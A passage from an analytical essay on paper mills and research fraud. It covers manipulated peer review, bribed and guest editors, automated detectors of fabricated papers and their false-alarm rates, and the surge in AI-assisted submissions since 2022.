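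This history weakens the statistical result as independent evidence. When a journal suspects an editor, it re-examines that editor's papers and may retract many of them, which makes the editor stand out in the test. According to Knowledgespeak, the publisher PLOS said it had already dealt with the cases that Richardson and colleagues identified. PubPeer comments partly avoid this problem because they come from readers, but readers also look harder at people already under suspicion. The test also works only after somebody has caught some of an editor's papers, so it could not have stopped the earliest ones.

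Even taken at face value, the figures show that editors whom nobody flagged handled almost 70 per cent of the journal's retracted papers. Some of those papers contained honest errors, and others were probably fabrications that deceived honest people. Corrupt editors can explain a concentration of bad papers, but they do not explain most of the retractions at *PLOS ONE*.

Hindawi's journals also named their editors. In the ten journals with the most retracted and criticised papers, Richardson and colleagues flagged 53 editors for retractions, six of them at more than one journal. They ran a similar test on IEEE conferences, treating each conference as a single editor because a small team usually chooses the papers, and flagged 84 for retractions. At least seven conference series had an unusual number of papers with tortured phrases every year they ran, for three years or more.

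### Invented reviewers and paid editors

Authors can deceive an honest editor by supplying a fake reviewer. Many journals ask authors to suggest reviewers because suitable people are hard to find. As Medical Brief explains, an author can give a real scientist's name with somebody else's email address. The editor invites what looks like a qualified expert and receives a report from an unknown person. In 2022 the Elsevier journal *Thinking Skills and Creativity* retracted nearly 50 articles for this reason.

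Real reviewers can collude too. Before Hindawi announced its first large batch of retractions in 2022, its investigators found reviews with duplicated text, reviewers who replied extremely quickly, and a few people who had reviewed a great many papers. An editor who saw only one such review would think it merely lazy, because the pattern appears only when somebody compares reviews across papers.

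Publishing reviewers' names lets outsiders spot possible conflicts of interest. A reader told Frontiers that the reviewer of one of its articles might have one. Research Information's *Frontiers “uncovers peer review manipulation network”* reports that the resulting inquiry led to 122 retractions across five Frontiers journals. Frontiers also linked the network to more than 4,000 articles at seven other publishers and said those articles deserved further scrutiny.

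Some mills offered editors money directly. Wise (2024), in *Bribery of journal editors, from China to Jordan*, describes Facebook posts in which an employee of Olive Fruit Academic, a Chinese publishing-services company, sought editors willing to cooperate for money and offered reviewers $5 per review. To attract editors, he posted images of bank transfers to a Jordanian company, which totalled $8,550 over seven weeks, at $840 or $1,000 for each accepted paper.

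These images were advertising, so they could be exaggerated. But some payment references contained paper titles, and Wise traced two of the papers to Hindawi journals, which had accepted them two and three days before the payments. Hindawi has since retracted both. An investigation by *Science* and Retraction Watch found more than 30 editors of reputable journals involved with several mills, according to George Washington University's *Paper Mills Are Bribing Journal Editors as Retractions Soar*. Publishers including Elsevier and Taylor & Francis said mills regularly offered their editors bribes.

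A mill can easily afford such payments. If the author places on a paper sell for about $3,000 in total, the mill keeps $2,100 after a $900 bribe. Ignoring resubmission, the bribe is worth paying if fewer than 70 per cent of the mill's papers would be accepted without it. A cooperative editor also lets the mill promise customers acceptance before they pay.

### How special issues handed over the decision

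A special issue can give an outsider control over a whole collection of papers, while a corrupt editor on a journal's regular board has to work among colleagues. As guest editor, the outsider may propose the theme, invite the authors, choose the reviewers and recommend what to accept.

*Tipster’s Note Offers View of Academic Publishing’s Achilles Heel* (Moens, 2023) describes an anonymous email that reached about 40 journal editors in April 2022. The email alleged that a group took bulk orders for papers, then proposed special issues to dozens or even hundreds of journals. If a journal agreed, members of the group could become guest editors and approve the papers they had sold. Moens could not verify the sender's identity, and the researcher accused of leading the scheme denied the allegations.

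Events at several journals gave the account some support, though. One academic named in the email said that the accused researcher had run about 20 special issues under the academic's name. Elsevier investigated two special issues of *Aggression and Violent Behavior* and found nonsensical figures, authors with little or no scientific record and badly compromised peer review. The journal retracted all 69 articles it considered affected. An Elsevier spokesperson conceded that "perhaps too much faith was given to the Guest Editors."

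Wise found a special issue that a mill seems to have organised by itself. The mill, Olive Fruit Academic, had advertised for 100 papers for an issue of Hindawi's *Scientific Programming*. One guest editor supposedly worked at a university in Louisiana, but Wise found no trace of him there and concluded that he did not exist. The same name was on three since-retracted papers in other Hindawi special issues. Another guest editor's email address had previously been the company's contact address.

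Publishers had financial reasons to keep offering special issues. Guest editors usually work unpaid and bring in authors, who typically pay a fee when an open-access journal accepts their paper. The open-access publisher MDPI went from nearly 400 special issues in 2013 to nearly 56,000 a decade later. MDPI told Moens that its special issues go through the same peer review as its regular issues, but that review offers little protection if a dishonest guest editor chooses the reviewers.

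Regular editors can still intervene. The editor of *Information Processing & Management* noticed that a guest editor was recommending an abnormally high number of papers for acceptance, which was reason enough to doubt the process. He questioned how the reviews were done, gave three warnings and cancelled the issue. At *International Journal of Biological Macromolecules*, another Elsevier title, the publisher became aware of manipulated review in guest-edited issues in 2025, long after Hindawi's troubles had made the risk obvious. The journal has retracted 120 papers as a result, according to Retraction Watch's *Biology journal pulls 100+ articles and counting from special issues*.

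### Was peer review ever meant to detect fraud?

Smith (2010), in *Classical peer review*, lists four main aims of peer review: selecting what to publish, improving it, detecting errors and detecting fraud. Its defenders, however, often say it was never meant to catch fraud. In his 2006 essay, Smith writes that review catches fraud only by chance, because it works on trust. Editors did not give reviewers the records they would have needed to investigate.

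The defence is therefore fair to an honest reviewer who accepted a convincing fabrication. It does not excuse a journal for publishing nonsense, since detecting errors was always part of the job. It also does not apply to bribed editors or invented reviewers, because then the journal never carried out the independent review it claimed.

Readers often treat peer review as a guarantee. Smith describes a journalist who wanted to put a controversial *BMJ* article on the front page of the *Financial Times*. The news editor asked whether the article had been peer reviewed, and seemed ready to run the story if it had. Employers make a similar assumption when they count papers towards a promotion.

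Acceptance is evidence that a paper is honest only if journals accept a smaller share of fabricated papers than of honest ones. Suppose a journal receives 900 honest papers and 100 fabrications and accepts 30 per cent of each. It publishes 270 honest papers and 30 fabrications, so one paper in ten is fabricated, the same share as before review, even though the reviewers may have removed many badly designed studies. If a corrupt editor instead accepts 90 of the fabrications along with the 270 honest papers, a quarter of the published papers are fabricated, which makes them less trustworthy as a group than the submissions.

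### Separating detection, investigation and sanction

At present, the same journal editors may receive a complaint about a paper, question its authors and decide whether to retract it. Their publisher may have earned fees from the paper and appointed the editor who accepted it. Richardson and colleagues propose separating detection, investigation and sanctioning, and keeping people with conflicts of interest out of all three. They also want proper funding and technology for detection, which now depends heavily on isolated volunteers.

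Under such a system, an outside group might search publishers' records for editors with unusually many bad papers. Investigators with access to correspondence, reviewers' identities and raw data would then establish what happened, and someone else would decide the penalty. The proposal doesn't specify who would do each job or who would pay. Passing cases between bodies could also slow a process that already takes years.

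Even so, there is good reason to keep detection separate from punishment. With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, one or two of the 33 *PLOS ONE* editors flagged through PubPeer comments could have been flagged by chance. Others might be honest people whom a mill targeted with invented reviewers. Pesquisa FAPESP reports that one editor whom *Nature* identified from the data said he had not realised that submitting his own work to a special issue he was editing was a conflict of interest, and no statistical test can establish whether he was telling the truth.

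Outsiders trying to detect fabricated papers would also need the data. Researchers could analyze *PLOS ONE* this way because it publishes its editors' names in machine-readable form, which few journals do. Wiley used to offer similar files for Hindawi's journals but no longer provides them publicly. Richardson and colleagues archived a copy from April 2024, so other researchers can still repeat the Hindawi analysis, but they can't use it to check papers accepted since then.

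## How well do automated detectors work?

Reviewers see one manuscript at a time, but software can search millions of papers for signs that a mill produced them. Such a detector looks for a trace that some method of fabrication leaves behind, such as a reused photograph or a strange synonym. It cannot tell whether an experiment took place, and it leaves the quality of the science to reviewers or AI judges. Researchers describe its accuracy by its sensitivity, which is the share of fabricated papers that it flags, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound papers that it flags by mistake.

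### Reused images and impossible numbers

Photographs of two real experiments always differ slightly, so if the same picture appears under two different labels, at least one label is wrong. In *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications*, Bik, Casadevall and Fang (2016) looked for such repeats by eye in 20,621 papers from 40 journals. Bik went through all the papers, and Casadevall and Fang independently reviewed each suspicious figure. They counted a paper only if all three agreed, and 782 papers, or 3.8 per cent, met that standard.

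In 230 of these papers, the same picture appeared twice unchanged, which can easily happen by accident when someone assembles a figure. Another 356 contained pictures that matched after being shifted, rotated or reflected, and 196 contained altered images, such as a photograph with the same group of cells pasted in twice. Rotated and altered copies are harder to explain as accidents.

Even a correct match may reflect a mistake rather than fraud. Bik, Fang and colleagues, in *Analysis and Correction of Inappropriate Image Duplication*, examined 960 papers from the journal *Molecular and Cellular Biology* and found inappropriately duplicated images in 59. Of those 59 papers, 41 were corrected, 5 were retracted, and 13 led to no action. The researchers concluded that most of the duplications were mistakes in preparing figures.

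The count also depends on which duplicated images the checker considers wrong. Another researcher had reported duplicated images in 24.2 per cent of 120 papers from three cancer journals. When Bik and colleagues screened 427 papers from the same journals, they found problems in only 6.8 per cent, because they accepted a duplicated image if it showed the same experiment both times.

Software can now make these comparisons. Image-checking programs reduce each picture to a set of distinctive features, so they can recognise it even after someone has rotated, cropped or resized it. They can also compare a new figure with a large database of images from earlier papers. Bik's screen covered only repeats within a single paper, and no human checker could remember enough pictures to search the whole literature. A person still has to decide whether each match has an innocent explanation.

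Contradictions between a paper's numbers can also reveal fabrication. Suppose 20 people each rate a treatment with a whole number from 1 to 7. Their ratings add up to a whole number, so the average must be a multiple of 0.05, and a paper that reports an average of 3.47 must contain a mistake. Researchers call this check the GRIM test. A program called statcheck looks for similar contradictions in p-values, which express how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect. It recalculates each p-value from the other statistics the paper reports.

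Both checks take almost no effort to run, but they also catch typing errors, and Richardson and colleagues left statcheck's automatic comments out of their count of criticised papers. The GRIM test stops working for samples of 100 or more people, because any average to two decimal places is then possible. Neither check will find a contradiction if somebody invents a whole dataset and analyses it correctly.

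### Tortured phrases

Tortured phrases usually come from a text spinner, a simple program that disguises copied text by replacing words with synonyms from a thesaurus. The spinner does this even inside technical terms, whose wording is fixed, so "breast cancer" becomes "bosom peril" and "random forest", a standard machine learning method, becomes "arbitrary timberland". Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021) first described these expressions in *Tortured phrases*, and suspected that authors were misusing software that translates, rewrites or generates text.

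The same three researchers built the Problematic Paper Screener, which compares published articles with a list of known tortured phrases. It goes through about 130 million articles every week, according to The Conversation's *Problematic Paper Screener* (2025), and the list has grown to more than 8,000 phrases. People then assess the flagged articles, which is necessary because an article can be flagged just for quoting a phrase. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025), an essay about tortured phrases in research on data visualisation, predicts that the screener will flag it.

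A single odd phrase might be a bad translation, but several different ones in the same paper are strong evidence that somebody disguised copied text. By early 2025 the screener had flagged more than 18,000 articles with at least five different odd phrases each. Journals had retracted only 2,900 of them, about 16 per cent, according to *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences* (2025).

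The screener misses any phrase that nobody has added to the list. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) reports that a close reading of 101 papers found tortured phrases in two. The screener found only nine more such papers among the 7,375 from the researchers' original search. Two cases are too few for a precise estimate, so the audit puts the true share between 0.2 and 7 per cent, or about 15 to 500 of the 7,375 papers. The screener may therefore have found most of them or hardly any.

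Other software can suggest additions to the list. Martel, Lentschat and Labbé (2024), in *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature*, used a language model to find wording that was unlikely in its context. Their best method found 87 per cent of the tortured phrases in a test set, but 39 per cent of its suggestions were wrong, so experts still had to check each one.

Even matching text against a fixed list of phrases is error-prone. In *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector*, Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues compared the screener with a new program that used the same list. Of the first 200 results they checked, 100 were correct detections, 48 were false positives and 52 were misses. Many of the errors had mundane causes, such as special characters and text inside tables.

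### Classifiers and simple warning signs

A text classifier learns from examples, so nobody has to list suspicious phrases in advance. For *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (*BMJ*, January 2026), Scancar, Byrne and colleagues used BERT, a fairly small language model. They collected the titles and abstracts of 2,202 retracted cancer papers that Retraction Watch had linked to mills and 2,202 presumably genuine papers as controls. They used most of these for training and the rest for tuning and testing. The classifier estimates how likely each sentence is to come from a mill paper and averages the results. It flags the paper if the average passes a threshold, which the researchers set to limit false alarms.

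The classifier correctly labelled 91 per cent of 551 papers that it had not seen. It flagged 87 per cent of the mill papers and 4 per cent of the controls. The researchers then tried it on 6,194 other papers, in which image specialists had identified the suspects. It again flagged 87 per cent of the suspected mill papers, but only 1 per cent of the controls.

In the full screen of 2,647,471 cancer papers from 1999 to 2024, the classifier flagged 261,245, or 9.87 per cent. It flagged 36 per cent of the papers whose first author worked in China and 2 per cent of those from the United States.

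The reliability of these figures depends mainly on the control papers. The researchers wanted controls that mills were unlikely to have written, so they took many from four leading journals and from Norway, Sweden and Finland. An ordinary, honest paper from a busy provincial hospital might look more like a mill paper than any of these. The training controls included 101 papers by researchers in China, but all came from the four leading journals.

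We can learn very little from the mill papers the classifier missed about how often it would flag an honest Chinese paper. The researchers found it somewhat reassuring that 90 per cent of these missed papers came from China, against 47 per cent of all the test papers. But half of the test papers were controls, few of them Chinese, so roughly 90 per cent of the mill papers must have been Chinese too. The classifier therefore missed Chinese mill papers about as often as others. A test on ordinary Chinese papers verified by hand would be much more informative, and the researchers suggest collecting such papers.

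Much simpler detectors use facts about the authors. Sabel, Knaack and colleagues (2025), in *Fake publications in biomedical science*, gave a paper one point for each of four signs: a private email address, a hospital affiliation, an institution with no more than 200 publications, and a country with at least 20 retractions linked to mills. They subtracted points for institutions with more than 1,000 publications and for very long author lists, and flagged any paper that scored more than two. A paper by an honest doctor who works at a small Iranian hospital and uses a private email address would score four and be flagged, regardless of its content.

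This rule flagged 94 per cent of 400 known fakes and 11.5 per cent of 400 presumably sound papers. The second group dated from 2000 and 2010, when mills were less active, so those papers were probably honest but not very similar to honest papers from 2023.

The choice of comparison papers can change a detector's measured false-alarm rate. In an earlier version of the study, Sabel's team tested a rule based on only two signs, a private email address and a hospital affiliation. The rule wrongly flagged 44 per cent of comparison papers from the same journals as the fakes, but only 1 per cent of papers from 2000 and 8 per cent of papers from 2010.

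A journal that relied on the rule could end up questioning nearly half of its honest authors. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, quotes the biologist Carl Bergstrom on the 44 per cent figure: "That's not a detector, it's a coin flip." This is a little harsh, since the rule also caught about 85 per cent of the fakes and a coin flip would have caught half.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a publisher receives 10,000 submissions and 5 per cent of them are fabricated. Its detector catches 90 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the sound papers. It flags 450 of the 500 fakes and 950 of the 9,500 sound papers. Because sound papers far outnumber fakes, 68 per cent of the 1,400 flags are wrong.

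Now suppose the mills change their methods and the detector catches only half the fakes. The sound papers haven't changed, so the detector raises as many false alarms as before.

| Per 10,000 submissions | Before mills adapt | After mills adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes flagged | 450 | 250 |
| Fakes missed | 50 | 250 |
| Sound papers flagged | 950 | 950 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 68% | 79% |
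| Flagged papers to examine per fake found | 3.1 | 4.8 |

The publisher's staff still have 1,200 flagged papers to examine, almost as many as before, but they find far fewer fakes. They may not notice the change, because the missed papers look like any other accepted papers.

Sabel and colleagues made a similar calculation with real data. Their rule flagged 16.3 per cent of a sample of papers from 2023. Given the rule's error rates, they estimated that 5.8 per cent of the papers were fabricated and that only 33.5 per cent of the flags were correct. The estimate is sensitive to the rule's false-alarm rate on modern papers. If that rate were 15 per cent instead of 11.5, the same number of flags would mean that only 1.6 per cent of the papers were fabricated.

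For the *BMJ* classifier, the researchers estimate that a 4 per cent false-alarm rate would make about 30 per cent of flags wrong if mills had written 10 per cent of cancer papers. With the lower false-alarm rate from their second test, fewer than 10 per cent would be wrong. But if mills had written only 3 per cent, an earlier estimate for biology and medicine as a whole, the 4 per cent rate would make about 60 per cent of flags wrong. The 261,245 flagged papers are therefore papers to check, and the researchers insist that a flag is not an accusation.

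A second check can remove many of the false alarms. If another detector had the same error rates but made its mistakes independently, running it on the 1,400 flagged papers in the example would leave 405 fakes and 95 sound papers flagged. Only 19 per cent of the remaining flags would be wrong, although the two checks together would miss 95 fakes. But real detectors often make the same mistakes. For instance, honest doctors with hospital affiliations may also tend to use private email addresses, in which case checking for both signs would remove fewer false alarms than two independent checks would.

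### What detectors do well

Even a detector whose flags are usually wrong can save a lot of work. In the example, it reduces the number of papers the publisher has to examine for every fake it finds from 20 to about three, or about five after the mills adapt. This makes detectors useful for triage, or deciding which papers deserve a closer look.

Three journals from a major publisher already use the *BMJ* classifier to flag cancer manuscripts at submission. People then investigate the flagged manuscripts, and the journals don't reject any based on the classifier alone.

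Detectors also make it practical to check old papers in batches. One example is IOP Publishing's withdrawal of nearly 100 conference papers in October 2026. Retraction Watch lists 43 retractions from a materials-science series, 29 from a physics series and eight from a series on earth and environmental science. No reviewer would reread all three series to find a known phrase like "savvy lattices", but a program can search them for it and pass the results to an editor.

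The Problematic Paper Screener's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists IOP, Elsevier, Springer Nature, Wiley and the STM Integrity Hub among the organisations that use the screener. For IOP, it lists retraction notices going back to August 2022.

Screening before publication may help too. The *Journal of Cell Biology*, which had long inspected manuscript images before publishing them, had the lowest rate of duplicated images in Bik's study, at 0.3 per cent. The highest was 12.4 per cent, at the *International Journal of Oncology*. Part of the gap may exist because authors prepare figures more carefully for a selective journal. Bik and colleagues also warned that if only some journals screen, authors with problematic images can submit elsewhere.

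### How a trace disappears

Most of these traces come from shortcuts. Mills reused photographs because realistic ones were hard to obtain, and some authors used text spinners to make copied text look new. Once better tools make a shortcut unnecessary, its trace disappears, even though the papers are just as false.

This is probably happening to tortured phrases. Cabanac could reproduce phrases from a 2022 paper with a text spinner but not with large language models, according to Retraction Watch's *Correction to a retraction highlights tortured phrases have been around longer*. He thinks language models may one day learn such phrases from the papers that contain them. For now, rewording copied text with a language model is unlikely to produce them. In the Hindawi journals that Clausse and colleagues examined, the screener's flags were most common among papers from 2020 to 2022. A drop in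 flags among newer papers would not by itself show that fraud has declined.

The phrases will still be useful for searching the archive, because a paper published in 2021 keeps its wording even if mills now write differently. A detector can therefore lead to retractions for years after it has stopped catching many new fakes, so the number of retractions is a poor measure of how well it protects a journal now.

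Realistic generated images pose a similar problem for image checks. Software that looks for repeats needs two copies of a picture, and a newly generated picture may have no copy. Other software looks for signs that a program generated the image, but those signs can differ between generators, and developers have strong commercial reasons to make the images more lifelike. The *BMJ* study also warns that automated image and text generation could make mill papers harder to detect.

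Text classifiers are also limited because they learn from papers that somebody has already caught. A typical mill paper takes more than three years to be retracted, so a classifier trained on retractions mostly learns how mills wrote several years ago. The number of papers that the *BMJ* classifier flagged grew until 2022 and then fell slightly. The researchers offer three possible reasons: publishers' efforts against mills may have started to work, mills may have adopted new templates after AI tools improved, or PubMed, the database they searched, may not yet have listed all the recent papers. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the first two would mean opposite things for journals.

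Honest writing has been changing too. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) analyses more than 600,000 abstracts and finds that scientists increasingly use longer words and write less readable text, and that these trends changed after 2022. A classifier's false-alarm rate may therefore be different on new papers than on older ones. In the example above, the rate stayed at 10 per cent after the mills adapted, but in practice it could rise.

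Mills may take longer to adapt to a detector that is kept secret. The three journals that use the *BMJ* classifier do not tell authors when it flags their papers, so that mills cannot learn from the result. The Problematic Paper Screener publishes the phrases it searches for, which lets anyone check its work but also lets a mill check a manuscript before submitting it. However, secrecy also prevents honest authors from objecting to a flag, because they do not know about it.

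New traces can also appear. Researchers at Columbia University checked the references in about 2.5 million biomedical papers. Of the 97.1 million references they could verify, 4,046 were probably fake, and the rate rose 12-fold from 2023 through 2025, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. References are easy to check, so this trace may not last long either. Fake references can also appear in real studies whose authors used AI software carelessly.

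### Following the links between papers

All of the checks so far can be run as item checks, on one paper at a time, and a mill can pass them by making each paper a little better. A mill has more trouble hiding that it produced many papers, because it saves money by reusing material and has to find customers for every paper. A source check uses the connections this creates between papers.

A shared author can help identify problem papers. Starting from 559 papers with duplicated images, Bik and colleagues checked 2,425 other papers by the same first and last authors. They found duplicated images in 11.1 per cent, nearly three times the rate in the sample the 559 came from. For 217 of the 559, they found at least one more problem paper. They found no duplication in most of the additional papers, so one problem paper is a reason to check its authors' other work but not to condemn it.

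One pharmacology journal, *Naunyn–Schmiedeberg's Archives of Pharmacology*, has tried both approaches. Researchers compared 12 proven fakes from the journal with 733 other articles on details such as authors' affiliations, and found hardly any difference. Separately, they searched other journals for the work in 2,056 manuscripts that the journal had rejected or authors had withdrawn, looking for versions under different authors' names. They found ten potential fakes, according to *How to fight fake papers*, a review of the research on mills. That is a small number, but a complete change of authors is much harder to explain innocently than a private email address.

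Identifying the network of 2,213 papers with shared images, about a third of which journals had retracted, relies on the same idea. Each photograph might look normal on its own, and becomes suspicious only when it also appears in a paper by different people about a different experiment.

The largest recent source check used adverts to identify papers, so it did not need to find anything wrong with the papers themselves. Abalkina and colleagues collected 4,407 adverts for places on conference papers from more than 200 social media and messaging channels. They searched for papers with the same or nearly the same titles and found 2,062 in the proceedings of 366 IEEE conferences from 2021 to 2026. IEEE did its own review and retracted 1,417 papers at once in late October 2026. Research-integrity experts consider this the largest single batch of retractions by any academic publisher, according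 to Wang (2026) in *创纪录的撤稿*, a report in the newspaper *China Science Daily*.

IEEE has retracted 1,622 of the 2,062 papers, or 79 per cent, compared with under 30 per cent for suspected mill papers in general. According to its notices, the papers may have been sold. An advert with a matching title is unusually clear evidence of a sale, and an editor can assess it without understanding the research. It doesn't show that the results are false, and some of the papers may describe real work. Research Information's *IEEE retracts approximately 1,400 papers following integrity review* (2026) reports the publisher's figure that the retracted papers make up less than 0.06 per cent of its conference papers over six years. The share that mills sold could be much higher, because that figure covers only the papers IEEE retracted in this batch.

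Better writing or more realistic images would not have protected these papers. To avoid the check, the mills would have had to stop publishing titles, which would make their product harder to sell. Some sellers will accept that. International Publisher already kept a journal's name secret until the customer had paid, and ARDA replaced its journals when Scopus dropped them. Source checks can go out of date too, but to evade them the mills have to change how they do business, which is probably slower and more expensive than rewording a manuscript.

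A source check can also do more damage when it is wrong, because it casts doubt on everything from the same source. Of the 109 IEEE-sponsored conferences with at least five matching papers, 95 took place in India. A publisher that responded by distrusting all Indian conferences would penalise thousands of honest researchers, much as the hospital and email rules do. Abalkina's team avoided this by matching individual papers to individual adverts, so IEEE had specific evidence to review in each case.

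## What changed when language models made papers cheap to write?

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, extra papers that ordinary researchers write with language models have joined the mills' papers in the same review queues. Ordinary researchers far outnumber mill customers. A researcher who writes one extra paper a year this way may have done nothing wrong, and leaves none of the links between papers that can expose a mill.

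In *Is growth always good news?*, Dahl (2026), head of the widely used submission system ScholarOne, contrasts hiring a paper mill with using a language model. Anyone who hires a mill has to find a seller and pay, and knows they are crossing a line. Someone who asks a model to draft a manuscript can easily decide that the research is their own and the tool only helped with the writing. Dahl thinks this reasoning does more damage than bad intent because many more people will adopt it.

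### More submissions, but not more reviews

Elsevier received more than 4.2 million submissions in 2025, about 20 per cent more than in 2024. Springer Nature's submissions rose by more than 30 per cent, to 3.1 million. Submissions to arXiv, a site where scientists post papers before peer review, rose by 14.3 per cent, to 284,486. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) compares these increases with the growth in scientific publications over much of the twentieth century, which was 4 to 6 per cent a year. The publishers' totals overstate the number of new papers, because a manuscript that three journals reject counts three times.

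Growth has since sped up. Submissions to journals on ScholarOne rose 33 per cent year on year in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 17 per cent a year earlier. They rose 81 per cent at journals that had been getting fewer than 15 a quarter, and 20 per cent at those getting more than 1,500. Small journals often depend on part-time editors and volunteers, so submissions grew fastest at the journals least able to check them.

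Editors were already rejecting more papers without review, with 1.69 desk rejections for every acceptance in 2022 and 2.49 in 2025. Dahl treats the increase as a rough sign of falling quality, but editors who cannot find reviewers may also reject borderline papers they would once have sent out for review.

Reviewers have become harder to find. Achim cites data from Silverchair, ScholarOne's owner, in which researchers accepted 43 per cent of review invitations in 2018 and 22 per cent in 2024. To get two reviews, an editor therefore had to send about five invitations in 2018 and about nine in 2024. But the number of invitations more than doubled in the same data while the acceptance rate roughly halved, so researchers may be doing about as many reviews as before.

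This decline began before language models. At six ecology and evolution journals, the share of invitations that led to a completed review fell from about 56 per cent in 2003 to 37 per cent in 2015.

### Who is writing the extra papers?

Contaldi (2026) used arXiv's monthly counts to date the surge, without trying to detect AI-written text. The number of papers outside computer science grew by 8.1 per cent a year from January 2022 to November 2025, close to arXiv's long-run rate. From December 2025 to September 2026, it was 17 per cent above that trend. The change came shortly after AI companies released models that could work through long tasks with little supervision. In September 2026, arXiv received 40,363 submissions, its highest monthly total.

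The increase was largest in mathematics, where submissions rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later. Contaldi calculates that about two-thirds of this growth came from a rise in the number of different authors, from 8,267 to 13,536. The rest came from higher output per author and smaller teams. The number of authors with more than five papers in the month rose from 3 to 53, and papers with a single author nearly tripled.

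Growth in theoretical particle physics papers rose from 4.3 per cent in 2025 to 21.6 per cent in 2026, while growth in experimental particle physics papers fell from 13.8 to 10.6 per cent. We would expect this if models can do a theorist's desk work but cannot run experiments. The evidence is circumstantial, and it does not show whether the extra papers are any good. If models can now complete a research problem, as Contaldi suggests, many of the new mathematics papers could be sound, although someone still has to check them.

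An AI agent collected the data, ran the analysis and wrote the first draft for Contaldi's own paper in under four hours. Contaldi intervened about 60 times and thinks the same work would otherwise have taken at least a week.

Earlier models may have raised output too, but it is unclear by how much. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million papers posted up to June 2024 on arXiv, the biology site bioRxiv and the social-science site SSRN. They assumed that an author adopted a language model when one of their abstracts first looked AI-assisted. After that date, adopters' output rose by 36.2 per cent on arXiv, 52.9 per cent on bioRxiv and 59.8 per cent on SSRN, relative to similar authors who showed no sign of using AI. Researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, many of whom presumably write in a second language,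 gained the most, up to 89.3 per cent.

Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that dating adoption by an author's first flagged abstract can by itself create an apparent rise in output. If a detector flags each abstract with a probability of 20 per cent, an author has a 20 per cent chance of at least one flag in a month with one paper and a 59 per cent chance in a month with four. The first flag therefore tends to come in a busy month. The month before it has no flagged papers by definition, so it tends to be quiet, and output seems to rise afterwards even if the author's habits never changed.

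To test this on real data, Renault and colleagues replaced the AI detector with a rule that flagged any abstract containing an ordinary word such as "data" or "paper". The apparent rise in output was just as large. They claim only that this method cannot measure the effect of language models, not that there is none.

Contaldi's counts suggest that any early effect on arXiv outside computer science was small, but they don't rule one out, because few authors in those fields may have been using language models. Liang, Manning and Zou (2025) estimated that by September 2024 language models had modified up to 22 per cent of computer-science papers but only up to 9 per cent of mathematics papers. If a tenth of authors had each written 36 per cent more papers, the total would have risen by less than 4 per cent, which could easily go unnoticed in a trend lasting almost four years.

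### What one journal found in its own files

In April 2026, four editors of *Organization Science*, a leading management journal, reported in *More Versus Better* on 6,957 submissions and 10,389 reviews that the journal had received since January 2021 (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026). They could compare the submissions with the journal's editorial decisions. They used Pangram, a commercial detector, to score how heavily each text relied on AI writing. For submissions they scored the abstract, and a check of about 230 full manuscripts found that a high abstract score usually meant heavy AI use throughout.

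The journal received 42 per cent more submissions between January 2024 and November 2025 than in the same months of the previous two years. The number of submissions with little or no AI writing fell, so papers with more AI writing account for the whole increase. Gartenberg and colleagues conclude that AI drove the growth. They are probably right about much of it, but some authors must have used AI on papers they would have submitted anyway.

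Editors turned away the most heavily AI-written papers much more often:

| AI score of abstract | Submissions since ChatGPT | Desk-rejected | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

By these figures, editors handled about 8 submissions for every invitation to revise when papers scored under 15 per cent, and about 32 when they scored over 70 per cent. The journal kept up by expanding from six deputy editors to eleven and from about 30 active senior editors to 60, all of them volunteers. Some deputy editors now handle more than 250 manuscripts a year.

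However, using AI may not be what gets a paper rejected. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers with high and low AI scores by the same author, the association with rejection was no longer statistically significant. In a reply from the French business school EDHEC, *In defense of more and better AI in the production and review*, Thiel (2026) argues that this result should have been a main finding instead of a footnote. Thiel concludes that differences between authors who use AI heavily and those who don't entirely explain the association.

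"Entirely" is too strong, because that comparison relies only on authors who submitted several papers with different scores, so it could miss a modest effect. But Thiel is right that discouraging AI might do little to improve the papers, since authors with weak manuscripts may be more likely to use AI. Gartenberg and colleagues point out that the journal has too many AI-written submissions whichever explanation is correct.

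Thiel also discusses authors who write in a second language. Teams based entirely outside English-speaking countries had a desk-rejection rate about 32 percentage points higher than other teams with similar AI scores and readability, and using AI did not narrow the gap. Thiel suspects editors are partly reacting to unfamiliar ways of building an argument, but the journal's data are not enough to separate this from differences in topic, method or quality.

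Career incentives also seem to matter. In 2005 the University of Texas at Dallas began ranking business schools by their publications in a fixed list of journals, which includes *Organization Science*. Gartenberg and colleagues matched 48 schools that published markedly more in those journals after the ranking began with 48 that had published similar amounts before 2005 but responded less. After ChatGPT's release, submissions rose more at the responsive schools than at the others, by about one extra paper per school every ten months. Papers with AI scores above 15 per cent account for all of that difference.

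The result is weaker but still holds when schools in mainland China and Hong Kong are excluded. Gartenberg and colleagues call their measure of incentives noisy, because schools rarely publish what they pay or promote people for. Even so, the result fits the history of the mills, whose customers were also responding to employers who count papers.

### What AI-written reviews leave out

More than 30 per cent of recent reviews at *Organization Science* also show some AI writing. Gartenberg and colleagues counted words associated with five subjects: theory, contribution, clarity, data and statistical methods. They compared reviews of the same manuscript, allowing for each reviewer's usual interests. Reviews with more AI writing discussed theory more and data less. Reviews that scored over 70 per cent for AI writing also covered a narrower range of subjects than those with no detectable AI writing.

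Word counts are a crude measure because a review can mention data often without examining them well. Still, a shift away from data is a concern, because a reviewer is unlikely to notice signs of fabrication, such as an implausible sample or measurement, without looking closely at the data.

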